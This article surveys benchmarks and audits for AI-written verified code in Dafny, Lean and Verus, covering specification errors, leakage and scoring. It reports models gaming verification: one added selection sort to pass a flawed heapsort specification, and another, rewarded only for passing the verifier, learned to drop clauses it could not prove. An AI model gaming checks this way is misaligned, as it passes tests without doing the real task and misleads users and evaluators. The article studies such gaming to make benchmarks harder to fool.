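A program can satisfy the imperative rule and still use the wrong algorithm. The team asked WybeCoder for heapsort, which sorts an array by repeatedly removing the largest element from a heap, and wrote specifications for its three routines. One specification omitted the requirement that the routine leave elements outside the heap unchanged. Without that guarantee, the model could not prove that the final array was sorted, so it added a second sorting algorithm, selection sort, to the main routine, and the result met the overall specification. A person noticed the extra sort while reading the code. After the team added the missing condition, the system verified a proper heapsort, about 2,000 lines long including proofs.

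Other systems only give the model an instruction. In *Maestro* (2026), the coding agent's prompt requires it to follow any method or running time that the task specifies, and otherwise to use a suitable standard algorithm. The prompt also warns against choosing a slower program just to simplify the proof. Such an instruction is enforced only if something checks the result.

### Ghost functions

Dafny and Verus offer a partial safeguard of their own. A programmer can mark a function as *ghost*, so that specifications and proofs can use it but the running program cannot. If the postcondition for the list maximum calls a ghost function `maxSpec`, the verifier rejects an implementation that just returns `maxSpec(xs)`.

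Bursuc and colleagues use ghost functions in the vericoding benchmark for this reason, but say that doing so only partly solves the problem. A model can read the body of the ghost function and write the same steps in an ordinary one. It then has to prove that the two functions give the same result, which is often easy if they have the same structure.

In Verus, a macro can do the rewriting. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes one that compiles many kinds of specification code into ordinary executable code. One version also tries to prove that the compiled code matches the original, though the proof sometimes fails. The benchmark uses the macro to run specifications. If a ghost function restates the program, a model could apply the macro to a copy of that function and get the program and much of its proof without writing either.

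Bursuc and colleagues think some leakage is unavoidable, because a specification usually conveys at least "the spirit" of an implementation. They expect models to exploit it and hold the specification's writer responsible. That seems right for a user who wants verified software, since a correct program is just as useful if it was copied from the specification. It is less satisfactory for a benchmark, which has to show what the model contributed.

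### A slow program as the specification

Sometimes a restating specification is what the user needs. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, give an agent a working Lean function `f` and ask for a faster function `f'` with a proof that

```
f(x) = f'(x)   for every allowed input x
```

The existing function `f` is the specification. Its author can use the simplest correct algorithm, even if it is slow, and anyone can run it to see what it does. Requiring equality with `f` also covers all of its behaviour, whereas a separate specification might omit some of it. Copying `f` would make the proof trivial but the program no faster, so it would earn nothing.

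One of the team's examples from VERINA is the longest increasing subsequence. The original program tries both taking and skipping each element, so it explores `2ⁿ` possibilities for an increasing list of `n` elements. The agent's replacement works from the end of the list and records the length of the longest increasing subsequence starting at each element. For [3, 1, 2], it records length 1 for the last element, length 2 for the middle element, since 2 can follow 1, and length 1 for the first. The answer is the largest recorded length, 2.

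The number of steps now grows with the square of the list's length, and the program ran more than 4,000 times as fast in the team's tests. The proof needed a lemma showing that a table lookup gives the same result as the original recursion for every remaining part of the list and every possible preceding element. Like the lemma for the list maximum, it has to cover every state the program might be in partway through, not only its starting state.

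With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found faster replacements, with proofs, for 156 of VERINA's 189 reference programs. The median speedup was 1.12 times, counting programs without an improvement as 1, and 38 programs became more than twice as fast. Timing noise can produce differences as small as the median, so the team ran the old and new versions in repeated pairs.

The team also translated applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. Across 17 of them, agents wrote 92 faster functions and proved them equal to the translated ones. With these functions, the applications ran 1.12 times as fast on average. The proofs cover only the Lean code, and only tests connect the translations to the original software. Most of the optimised versions were still much slower than the originals.

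This approach has a long history in formal methods, where engineers prove a simple program correct and then *refine* it into a faster one. It also works for lower-level code. In the BigNum tasks, the specification adds two integers but the program must add two lists of bits, so copying the plus sign from the specification does not solve the task.

Equality has two drawbacks as a specification. If the original function is wrong, every function equal to it is wrong in the same way, so somebody still has to check the original. Equality can also be too strict, because when any of several answers would do, the new program still has to return the same one as the old program.

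### A test for restating specifications

Three questions help a reader judge a task. Can someone run the specification to produce an answer, or only to check one? Would pasting it in as the implementation solve the task with little or no proof? If so, does the task forbid this, and does anything enforce the rule?

| Task | Produces an answer when run? | Does pasting it in solve the task? | What prevents this? |
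|---|---|---|---|
| List maximum, specified as a fold | yes | yes | nothing |
| List maximum, specified by membership and an upper bound | no | no | no rule needed |
| CLEVER's Fibonacci relation | no | nearly, with a short induction | nothing |
| VERINA's count below a threshold, under WybeCoder's rules | yes | no | a language model rejects code without a loop |
| Verified optimisation of a slow function | yes | no | the new program must run faster |

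The Fibonacci row shows why the second question matters more than the first. Anyone can answer the second by rewriting the specification as a program, running the verifier and seeing how much proof is missing. SWE-Proof similarly checks that its specifications do not reveal the bug fix. The last question distinguishes enforced rules from requests. A speed test enforces its rule by measurement, whereas WybeCoder's rule depends on another language model's judgement.

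## The audits of CLEVER and VERINA, which found wrong and weak specifications

CLEVER's team spent about 40 minutes writing and reviewing each of its 161 specifications. In a 2026 audit, Sosso and colleagues found errors in about half of them. A wrong reference specification can cause the benchmark to reject a correct answer or accept a program that does the wrong thing.

### How the audit worked

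Three AI agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, attempted all 161 problems. For each problem, an agent wrote a specification from the description and tried to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's reference specification. It also wrote a program and tried to prove that it met the reference. In separate runs, it wrote and verified programs for its own specifications. Claude and GPT-5.4 had up to an hour for each attempt, and Kimi, which ran more slowly, had up to four.

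After each attempt at an equivalence proof, the agent reported success or one of three kinds of failure: it had run out of ideas or time, it had found an error that made the proof impossible, or the two specifications differed even though both were reasonable readings of the description. For the last two, the agent had to give an argument, typically a counterexample.

Sosso and colleagues merged Claude's reports from several runs into one verdict for each problem and checked Claude's work for mistakes. They then sent every finding about the benchmark to CLEVER's creators, who accepted all of them and are correcting the benchmark.

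The merged verdicts do not use the other two agents' reports, so those reports provide a further check. The audit found 81 problems with a faulty reference or a faulty helper function, and at least one of the two agents had reported the reference as faulty in 77 of them. GPT-5.4 also reported errors in eight references that are sound according to the audit. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the findings, since a model that remembered a reference would tend to reproduce it rather than reject it.

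### The errors in CLEVER

The audit found 80 arguably wrong references, 4 problems that are infeasible for other reasons, and 13 with a second defensible reading. Two problems are in two of these groups, so 95 have some defect and 66 have none.

In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the mistake was in how the team had expressed the requirement in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 references, was to write "and" where the specification needed "implies". Problem 152 supplies a list of scores and a list of guesses of equal length, and asks how far off each guess was. Its reference has roughly this form:

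```
the lists have equal length   and   the result is correct
```

The program must satisfy this for every pair of lists. If the lists have different lengths, the first half is false whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification. If the specification used "implies" instead of "and", it would require nothing of the program when the lengths differ.

Missing brackets caused another 12 errors. Lean groups "and" before "implies", so two separate rules can merge into one:

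```
intended:   (P implies Q) and (R implies S)
written:     P implies Q  and  R implies S
as read:     P implies ((Q and R) implies S)
```

The last line is true whenever `P` is false. Problem 45 asks for the area of a triangle, but missing brackets leave the area unconstrained unless the side length is zero, so any program that handles that case correctly would pass.

Other reference specifications state the wrong problem. Problem 94 asks for the digit sum of the largest prime in a list, but the reference uses the smallest prime, so for [3, 13] it requires 3 instead of 4. The palindrome specification that CLEVER's paper presents as an improvement is also among the 80.

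Two of the infeasible problems depended on conjectures that were open at the time of the audit. One is that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. The other is the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd `n` with `3n + 1` always leads to 1. A third problem asks for a root of a polynomial but allows only rational answers, and some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no rational root. The fourth has a faulty helper function for division.

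Trying to verify programs against the references exposed only about half of the errors. Claude proved a program correct for 34 of the 81 problems whose reference or helper was faulty.

### Three ways to count successes

CLEVER's own criterion requires both an equivalence proof and a correctness proof. In 2025, older models given less time met it on at most one problem. The table compares the audit's results under this criterion with results on subsets of the problems.

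| What counts as a success | Problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER's own criterion | all 161 | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| CLEVER's own criterion | 78 feasible ones with a sound reference | 59 | 55 | 35 |
| Program proved correct against the agent's own valid specification | 157 feasible ones | 151 | 142 | 118 |

Claude's 59 successes include 4 from an extra run in which it could submit up to four specifications per problem. The other agents did not have this option.

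Claude succeeds on 37% of all 161 problems and on 76% (59) of the 78 sound ones. Its rate in the last row is 96.2%. That row keeps problems with a faulty reference because the agent never has to match it, but whether a specification counts as "valid" there depends on the agents' own judgement. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements, but neither Lean nor the CLEVER team confirmed them, so the 96.2% is less secure than the 59 successes. GPT-5.4 wrote verified programs for 72 of the 78 sound references (92.3%), a result that doesn't depend on such judgements. Writing and verifying a program is now nearly solved on CLEVER, and much of the remaining difficulty comes from having to match the reference.

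### Why one reference is not enough

Problem 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. CLEVER's reference specification ignores order, so for [3, −1, 2] it accepts both [3, 2] and [2, 3]. The agents' specifications keep the original order and accept only [3, 2]. The description supports either reading, but the agent fails because it has to prove the two specifications equivalent, and they are not.

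Allowing several attempts did not help much. In the extra run, Claude tried to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it had not matched with the previous prompt. Only 15 of its 290 specifications were equivalent to the reference, and these covered 11 problems. Many of the others could not have matched, because the reference was wrong.

Requiring equivalence can also reward a useless specification. CLEVER's test for two specifications `P` and `Q` is

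```
for every program f:
    f meets P on all inputs   exactly when   f meets Q on all inputs
```

If no program can meet `P` and no program can meet `Q`, both sides of the statement are false for every `f`, so the statement is true. For example, suppose two specifications contain the mistake from problem 152, but one requires the differences between scores and guesses and the other requires their sums. They are equivalent under this test because no program can meet either one on lists of unequal length. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit.

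Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, which would distinguish differences from sums on lists of equal length. Another remedy is to require a program that provably meets each specification. Neither remedy helps when a description can be read in two ways, which calls for a more precise description or a different scoring method.

### Testing the specifications of VERINA and CLEVER

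Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, looked for defects by random testing. They ran three checks on each of the benchmark's test cases, which pair an input with its expected output:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The expected output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for that input.

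If the first or second check fails, the specification is too strict or wrong. If the third fails, the specification is too weak, provided the problem has only one right answer. The tool can't try every other output, so it generates some at random and others by slightly changing the expected one. It might flip true to false, add a small number, or delete an element from a list.

One of their examples asks whether an array could have come from rotating a sorted array. A draft specification had the postcondition

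```
result = true   ⇒   the array is a rotation of a sorted array
```

For [1, 2, 3], the expected result is true, and it passes the second check. The third check flips the result to false. The implication then holds automatically, so the specification also accepts a program that always returns false.

The checks found 13 defects in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER within a day, on one laptop and without a language model. The VERINA tests took nine minutes. A slower comparison with newly generated specifications raised VERINA's total to 16 of 189, or 8.5%. Twelve of these were postconditions that were too weak, and four were incorrect. VERINA's developers have addressed 15 of the 16. In CLEVER, 16 of the 18 defects were weak postconditions, one was a possibly incorrect specification and one was a bug in an implementation.

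The audit found 80 faulty references in CLEVER, more than four times the 18 defects that the tests found. Fourteen of those 18 are also among the audit's 80, so the tests missed the other 66. Two more of the 18 are specifications that ignore order, including the one for problem 30, which the audit classifies as defensible.

This is partly because the tests used only the benchmark's own cases. Problem 152 fails only when its two lists have different lengths, and an ordinary test case would not include such lists. An equivalence proof must cover every input, so the audit's agents encountered these cases. Formulas stating that something exists are also hard to test randomly, because refuting one can require checking every possibility. CLEVER's team deliberately wrote specifications that Lean cannot evaluate, which probably made many of them hard to test.

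The 8.5% for VERINA is probably closer to the true rate. Feng and colleagues had their system write a new specification for 188 of the problems and used Harmonic's Aristotle to compare each with the reference. Aristotle proved 150 pairs equivalent, and the researchers read the other 38. A matching pair could still share an error, but unlike the random tests, this comparison covered all inputs.

### Comparing a specification with its program

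The equivalence score in VeriEquivBench doesn't need a reference specification. Zeng and colleagues first use Dafny to verify that the program meets the specification. They then check whether the specification allows any output other than the program's. To do this, they assume that an arbitrary value meets the specification and try to prove that the program would return the same value.

For example, suppose a program returns the larger of `a` and `b`, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least `a`. For the inputs 1 and 2, the program returns 2, but 5 also meets the specification, so the proof fails. The correct program gets no credit because its specification is too weak.

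In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input. Dafny may fail to find a proof even when the specification is strong, so they look for positive evidence of either strength or weakness.

To certify that a specification is strong, their tool calls the program twice on the same input and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the specification in this proof, not the code, so a successful proof means that the specification determines the output. To certify that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a mutant of the program that also meets the specification but gives a different output on some input.

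One VeriEquivBench program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. The tool replaced the whole program with one that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. On a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

The tool certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods from VeriEquivBench and dafny-synthesis. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 supplied certificates for another 336 for about $90, and the researchers completed the last four by hand. Dafny and a separate validator checked all the certificates. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

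Many of the benchmarks' own labels were wrong. In VeriEquivBench's single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. This rate probably doesn't apply to all of the benchmark's detailed specifications, because Silva and colleagues could include only programs that Dafny had verified, and a nearly empty specification is much easier to verify than a complete one. In dafny-synthesis, where people assigned the labels, 19 of about 185 specifications labelled strong were weak.

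A specification that is weak by this definition can still be correct. For example, if a search program may return any position where a number occurs, its specification should allow several outputs. A strong specification can also describe the wrong task. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, but the program and the specification both use the smaller, neither VeriEquivBench's score nor DafnyCert's certificate of strength will reveal the error. Silva and colleagues found one such specification in dafny-synthesis, which allows only one output, but not the one in the description. To catch these errors, Zeng and colleagues also have a language model translate the specification back into ordinary language, and a user or second model compares the translation with the original request.

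### Running specifications on harder tests

*Verus-SpecGym* tests specifications directly against the behaviour that a contest problem requires. It has 581 problems from Codeforces, and the model writes only a precondition and a postcondition for each. The evaluator checks whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

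Suppose the task is to find the first position of 20 in the sorted list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from zero. A precondition that requires every element to be larger than the one before it is too strict, because it rejects this valid list. A postcondition that only requires the returned position to contain 20 is too weak, because it accepts position 3 when the right answer is 1.

Good wrong outputs are hard to invent, so the benchmark takes many of them from Codeforces "hacks". These are inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs, and the broken program's output is a realistic wrong answer. The problems have an average of 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs each.

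In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the evaluator had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs. So for about 19% of the problems, its specifications accepted all of these but also an invalid input or incorrect output.

GPT-5.3 Codex judged specifications less reliably than these tests did. It was shown 191 of its own specifications that the tests had found to be wrong, and it approved 49 of them. This is a reason for caution about the 96.2% figure in the CLEVER audit, which relies partly on agents' judgements of their own specifications.

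In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) created harder tests for VERINA. They had language models write specifications, then had a stronger model write incorrect programs to satisfy any weak ones. When a weak specification accepted a program's wrong output, they added that output as a new test. This raised the average number of wrong outputs per problem from 13 to 1,114, and the model calls cost about $59 in total.

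With the new tests, GPT-5.5's score fell from 68.8% to 44.4% for writing specifications and from 96.8% to 86.2% for writing code. VERINA's original tests had missed many weak specifications, but flaws in the new tests may explain some of the fall. Bai and colleagues use VERINA's reference precondition to decide which inputs are invalid and its reference program to decide which outputs are correct, so any error in either becomes an error in the tests. The new tests could also reject a reasonable precondition because it differs from the reference, and Feng and colleagues found 14 VERINA problems with such preconditions.

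Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, check specifications with logic instead of tests but don't require full equivalence. Their benchmark lists the requirements that each specification must cover, and an automatic solver checks whether the model's postconditions imply them. A specification that requires a list's order to be kept implies one that ignores order, so the stricter reading of problem 30 would pass. For preconditions, the listed requirements must imply the model's, which prevents a model from making its task easier by excluding valid inputs. The model's program must also pass verification against the model's own specification.

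The methods differ in which errors they can detect:

| Method | Specification too weak | Specification too strict | Same error in specification and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence to a reference, as in CLEVER | detects it if the reference is sound | detects it if the reference is sound | detects it if the reference is sound |
| Feng and colleagues' random checks | detects it if the search finds a wrong output | detects it on the given test cases | detects it if the test cases show it |
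| VeriEquivBench's equivalence score | withholds credit, but cannot confirm weakness | only if the program violates the postcondition | misses it |
| DafnyCert's certificates | confirms it with a second program | only if the program violates the postcondition | misses it |
| Contest tests and hacks | detects it on the tests | detects it on the tests | detects it if the tests show it |
| VeriScale's adversarial tests | detects it on the tests | detects it on the tests | misses it if the reference program has the error too |

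VeriEquivBench's score and DafnyCert's certificate both compare a specification only with its program, so neither detects an overly strict precondition. For example, if a sorting specification permits only one-element lists, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it, and each permitted input has exactly one allowed output. The specification would pass both checks, although a single test with a two-element list would show that the precondition is too strict.

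## DafnyComp and Lean4Commit0, where several functions must fit together

The audits compared each specification with a description, a program or a set of tests. In software made of many functions, a specification must also be strong enough for the code that relies on it. When Dafny verifies a function that calls another, it ignores the code of the called function, or *callee*. It checks that the arguments meet the callee's precondition, then assumes only the callee's postcondition. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) credits this rule with making verification modular and scalable. A programmer can rewrite a function's body without disturbing its callers' proofs, as long as the specification stays the same.

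A single-function task has no callers, so it can't show whether a specification would be strong enough for one.

### Two functions that verify separately

One method below adds up the digits of a number, and the other adds up the whole numbers from 1 to `k`:

```
method digitSum(n: int) returns (sum: int)
  requires n >= 0
{
  sum := 0;
  var rest := n;
  while rest > 0
  {
    sum, rest := sum + rest % 10, rest / 10;
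  }
}

method triangle(k: int) returns (t: int)
  requires k >= 0
  ensures t == k * (k + 1) / 2
{ ... }
```

Dafny accepts both. Now suppose a caller passes the result of the first to the second:

```
var s := digitSum(n);
t := triangle(s);
```

For `n = 13`, the digit sum is 4 and the final result is 10. But Dafny rejects the second line because it cannot prove that `s` meets the precondition `k >= 0`. A digit sum is never negative, but `digitSum` has no postcondition, so Dafny must allow for values such as −5. Both lines verify once `digitSum` has the postcondition `ensures sum >= 0` and its loop has the invariant `sum >= 0`. The invariant holds because `sum` starts at 0 and each pass adds a digit between 0 and 9.

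The postcondition's required strength depends on the caller. If the caller instead divided 100 by `s`, the verifier would have to prove that `s` is not 0. The postcondition would then also have to state that `sum` is at least 1 whenever `n` is at least 1, and the loop would need another invariant, that `sum + rest` is at least 1 under the same condition. Someone who writes `digitSum` without seeing its callers cannot know which of these facts they will need. An exact postcondition, which equates `sum` with a recursive definition of the digit sum, implies all of them, but someone may still have to prove by induction that the recursive definition never gives a negative number.

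Preconditions cause similar conflicts. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that reverses an array by repeatedly calling `swap(a, i, j)`. If `swap` needlessly requires `i ≥ j`, the reversal cannot call it on a left-hand element followed by a right-hand one, and the fix is to weaken `swap`'s precondition. If the reversal's own precondition doesn't require the array to have `n` valid elements, its author must add that requirement, and every caller of the reversal then has to prove more. One repair can therefore force changes in callers or callees several calls away.

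### How DafnyComp chains puzzles together

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced DafnyComp in *Re:Form*, a paper on training small models to write Dafny specifications. A little fine-tuning had raised their models' DafnyBench scores above those of much larger commercial models, so they suspected that DafnyBench measured progress poorly. They wanted programs in which one function's specification had to be compatible with another's.

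DafnyComp is built from Python solutions to puzzles in a LeetCode dataset, limited to functions with one input, one output and fairly complex branching. Claude generated templates for which function calls which, and a pipeline combined the functions to follow those templates and tested the result. A language model then translated each program into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections. The benchmark includes only programs that Dafny verified.

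A separate paper by Xu, Li and colleagues, *Local Success Does Not Compose* (2025), describes DafnyComp in full. The 2025 version of the benchmark has 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions. The paper's final version (2026) adds 100 programs with other arrangements, such as one function that supplies two others, bringing the total to 400. The model receives each program without its preconditions, postconditions or invariants and must restore them all.

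In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. With eight attempts per program, the models produced syntactically valid Dafny for an average of 95.67% of the programs and verified an average of 3.69%, according to the paper's text. Its results table gives a lower verification average of about 1.3%. In the 2026 version, the best model verified 2% of the chains in eight attempts, and most verified less than 1%. Since 2% of 300 programs is six, these scores are too low to rank the models.

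Xu and colleagues also sorted 900 failures by cause, using automated error analysis and a manual check of a tenth of them:

| Failure type | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fragility | 39.2% | a digit-sum method does not guarantee the non-negative result that the next function requires |
| Mismatch between code and proof | 21.7% | a loop invariant does not describe what the loop does |
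| Unstable reasoning | 14.1% | a recursive function lacks an argument that it terminates |
| Other | 25.0% | syntax errors and timeouts |

### How much of the failure comes from combining functions

In the table, only specification fragility clearly concerns the boundaries between functions. A wrong invariant or a missing termination argument would also make a standalone function fail verification.

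Low scores are expected when every function in a program must verify. A model that succeeds on one function in three would verify only 1 in 27 three-function programs, or 3.7%, even if the functions' specifications always fit together. Xu and colleagues argue that added difficulty alone cannot explain so steep a fall from about 53% on DafnyBench. But DafnyBench supplies the preconditions and postconditions, and about a quarter of its programs need no hints, so the 53% is weak evidence of how often these models can write a whole specification for one function.

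*Re:Form* has a closer comparison. Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on small problems that typically need one or two functions and were translated from Python by the same kind of pipeline. The model verified almost none of those either, so at least for GPT-4o, most of the difficulty doesn't come from combining several functions.

The models also worked without error messages from Dafny. On DafnyBench, Breen and colleagues found that their feedback loop raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 68.5% in a single attempt to 92.7%, and GPT-5.5's from 54.6% to 88.9%. DafnyComp's construction suggests a similar effect. Claude did the translation one piece at a time, with feedback, and the project page for *Local Success Does Not Compose* reports a 47% success rate for that stage. Claude verified only 2.7% of the finished programs in one attempt. The two rates are not strictly comparable,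 because during construction Claude could choose the Dafny code as well as the specification.

The evaluation prompt in the 2025 paper may have lowered scores further. It describes the preconditions and postconditions as present and forbids changing them, although the task removes them. A model that followed the prompt literally would add only invariants and assertions.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to "a fundamental architectural limitation" of current models. The results in *Re:Form* are hard to reconcile with this. A 14-billion-parameter model with the same basic architecture verified 8.3% of 300 DafnyComp programs in one attempt after fine-tuning, and 14.0% after reinforcement learning. Its training data came from a pipeline similar to DafnyComp's, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style, but lack of training clearly accounts for some of the failures.

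A DafnyComp program can pass the verifier and still have useless specifications. In the earlier example, a model could satisfy Dafny by deleting everything that `triangle` requires and guarantees. When Yan and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing the verifier, it learned to leave out clauses it could not prove. They then added a reward for specifications that matched or exceeded the reference, and Dafny checked this with implications like those in Qian and colleagues' benchmark. With the added reward, a slightly smaller share of programs verified, but the specifications were much better.

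Newer systems handle many functions at once, but their goal is more modest. Proving that a program never reads invalid memory requires much less of each specification than proving that it computes the right answer. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues assigned one agent to each function of a C program. Each agent starts by assuming a specification for every function that its own function calls, and can later request that another agent strengthen or weaken the actual specification. On a 20,000-line parser for the certificates that identify websites, the system ruled out nearly all potential runtime errors within hours. *ConVer* (2026), which also uses language models to write specifications for C functions, verified between 82% and 96% of 45 programs, depending on the model.

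### Chained puzzles and real programs

DafnyComp's method takes little effort and lets researchers control the number of functions and how they connect. It also produces new combinations of existing functions. Xu and colleagues found no overlap with MBPP, but that is a weak test because the functions come from LeetCode.

DafnyComp's programs resemble real software only in that data passes between functions. They feed the answer to one puzzle into an unrelated one, and the second function usually needs little from the first beyond a valid input, such as a non-negative number. In a real program, functions often share data that outlives a single call. For example, an account's balance must equal the sum of its transactions after any sequence of deposits and withdrawals, and every function that changes the account has to preserve this. DafnyComp's functions have one input and one output, so they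 do little to test whether a model can handle such shared rules. The benchmark also excludes functions that call each other in a cycle.

### Relational specifications in Lean4Commit0

Li and colleagues built each Lean4Commit0 task from functions that already belong to the same library. They started from Commit0, a benchmark that asks models to write software libraries from scratch, and used 65 libraries in Python, 17 in Rust, 15 in C or C++, and 11 in Java. From each of these 108 libraries, they selected a few functions that users call directly and described their behaviour in Lean. The model must write 511 functions and prove 519 theorems in total, nearly five of each per library. The model gets credit for a library only if Lean accepts all the functions and proofs and the code follows the instructions about which algorithm to use.

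Some of the theorems are *relational specifications*, which describe how two or more functions behave together. One task comes from Fabric, a Python library for running commands on remote computers. Fabric's settings can come from several levels, from defaults up to runtime overrides, and a higher level takes precedence. The function `set` stores a value under a key at some level, and `get` looks it up. In simplified notation, the two theorems are

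```
get(set(cfg, k, v, level), k) = v

if lo < hi, then
get(set(set(cfg, k, v1, lo), k, v2, hi), k) = v2
```

Under the first theorem, looking up a key just after setting it returns the new value. Under the second, if a key is set to `v1` at a lower precedence level and then to `v2` at a higher one, looking it up returns `v2`. Neither theorem specifies how the configuration stores its data, so the model can choose a representation that suits the proof.

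The first theorem, as the paper prints it, applies to every existing configuration and every level. It therefore implies the second theorem and contradicts the precedence rule. Suppose someone sets a port number to 2222 as a runtime override and then sets a default of 22. Under the precedence rule, the lookup should return 2222, but the first theorem requires 22, so a program that respects precedence cannot satisfy both theorems. A simple table that ignores levels and keeps the latest value does satisfy them. A better first theorem would apply only when no higher level has a value for the key. The task would also need a theorem that a later, lower-level setting leaves the higher value in force.

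### Three checks on the specifications

Li and colleagues put every specification through three automated checks:

1. They run the original library on its own test inputs and confirm that the results satisfy the Lean specification.
2. They do the same with mutants of the library, whose results should violate the specification.
3. A language model scores the specification from 1 to 5, looking for statements that are trivial, irrelevant or duplicates of others.

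Every specification must pass the first check completely. The other two, mutant rejection and the review, are averaged as percentages, and a library needs an average of at least 80%. A library whose specifications reject every mutant can therefore qualify with a review score of 3 out of 5. On average, the specifications rejected 98.6% of the mutants and scored 82.7% in the review.

The first two checks depend on the inputs they use. The Fabric error appears only when a test sets a higher level and then a lower one, and apparently no test did so. The reviewing model was supposed to flag duplicates but let through a second theorem that follows from the first.

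### Planning the program and proof together

Li and colleagues compared three approaches. A plain agent has the specification and Lean's tools, a second agent writes the program before the proof, and the joint planner decides the structure of both before writing either. The table shows how many of the 108 libraries each approach solved, with the percentage in brackets.

| Model | Plain agent | Program, then proof | Joint plan |
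|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 (11.1%) | 14 (13.0%) | 20 (18.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 (9.3%) | 12 (11.1%) | 17 (15.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 (10.2%) | 14 (13.0%) | 19 (17.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 (13.9%) | 19 (17.6%) | 24 (22.2%) |

Joint planning added five or six libraries to each model's total. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so luck could explain a gain of five for any one model, but it is less likely to explain the gains for all four.

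With the same planner, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.6% of VERINA, over three times its rate here. The gap could arise even if relational theorems aren't much harder. A system that proves 75% of theorems would prove five in a row only 24% of the time, if its successes were independent. Each library also has the same limit as a single VERINA problem, $30 and three hours.

In another test with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent planned the program but not the proof. It solved 15 libraries, four fewer than without a separate planning stage, although the same kind of plan had helped slightly on VERINA and AlgoVeri. Li and colleagues suggest that functions that look reasonable individually can be hard to connect in a relational proof unless the agent planned for that proof. A difference of four libraries between single runs is weak evidence for this, but one of their cases illustrates it.

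The case is `memchr`, a library for searching through bytes. In [5, 8, 5], its forward search finds the first 5 at position 0 and its backward search finds the last at position 2. A relational theorem requires the two searches to agree on whether a byte occurs. The plain agent ran out of time, and the agent that started by writing the program chose a search with no upper bound, which broke the instructions about the algorithm. The joint planner limited both searches to positions within the list and specified what each result implies. If the forward search returns position `i`, the byte is at `i`. The backward search must then find the byte too, because its specification lets it return nothing only when no position holds the byte. The converse works the same way. These specifications were enough for the proof, although Lean, unlike Dafny, would also have let it examine the code of both functions.

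## VeruSAGE-Bench and Vero, drawn from real repositories

Lean4Commit0 requires about five functions per library. A verified operating system or storage system has hundreds of functions, and its specifications, lemmas and proofs are spread across many files. Several benchmarks take their tasks from projects like these. Most supply the code and require only proofs, but Vero can also require an agent to write the code.

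### Proof tasks from verified Rust systems

*VeruSAGE-Bench* has 849 proof-only tasks from eight Rust systems already verified with Verus. Each task is a single function or lemma. To extract a task, the team runs Verus in a logging mode that records every definition the verifier uses for that function or lemma. A script copies those definitions from across the project into one file. It then deletes the proofs and has Verus accept every specification without proof except the target's, which the model must prove.

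In 460 of the tasks, the original human proof relied on helper lemmas. The normal version of a task keeps the statements of these lemmas and lets Verus assume them. The "no-lemma" version deletes the statements, so the model has to work out which intermediate facts it needs.

These tasks average 498 lines of specification and 54 lines of human-written proof, compared with 8 and 11 for the short exercises in Verus-Bench. Loop invariants make up 64% of the proof lines in Verus-Bench but less than 2% in these tasks, because systems code has few loops. Their proofs rely much more on helper lemmas, induction and special solvers for bit operations.

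The next table shows results for Claude Opus 4.5. The no-lemma rates cover only the 460 tasks with helper lemmas, so they can be higher than the normal rates.

| Project | Tasks | Specification lines per task | Normal tasks proved | No-lemma tasks proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, logic library | 104 | 29 | 100% | 100% |
| Anvil, controller for server clusters | 63 | 2,037 | 83% | 41% |
| IronKV, distributed key-value store | 118 | 141 | 96% | 97% |
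| Memory allocator | 89 | 51 | 94% | 100% |
| Node Replication library | 29 | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| NRKernel, page table | 204 | 676 | 91% | 84% |
| Atmosphere, operating system | 157 | 731 | 93% | 96% |
| Persistent-memory storage | 63 | 249 | 97% | 93% |
| Vest, parsers | 22 | 29 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 849 | 498 | 94% | 87% |

Results improved quickly during 2025. With a general-purpose coding agent, o4-mini (April) proved 17% of the normal tasks, GPT-5 (August) 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) 94%. Memorisation probably explains little of this. The team received Atmosphere's code before its public release, and both Claude models did about as well on it as on the other projects. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also shared few lines with the human-written proofs.

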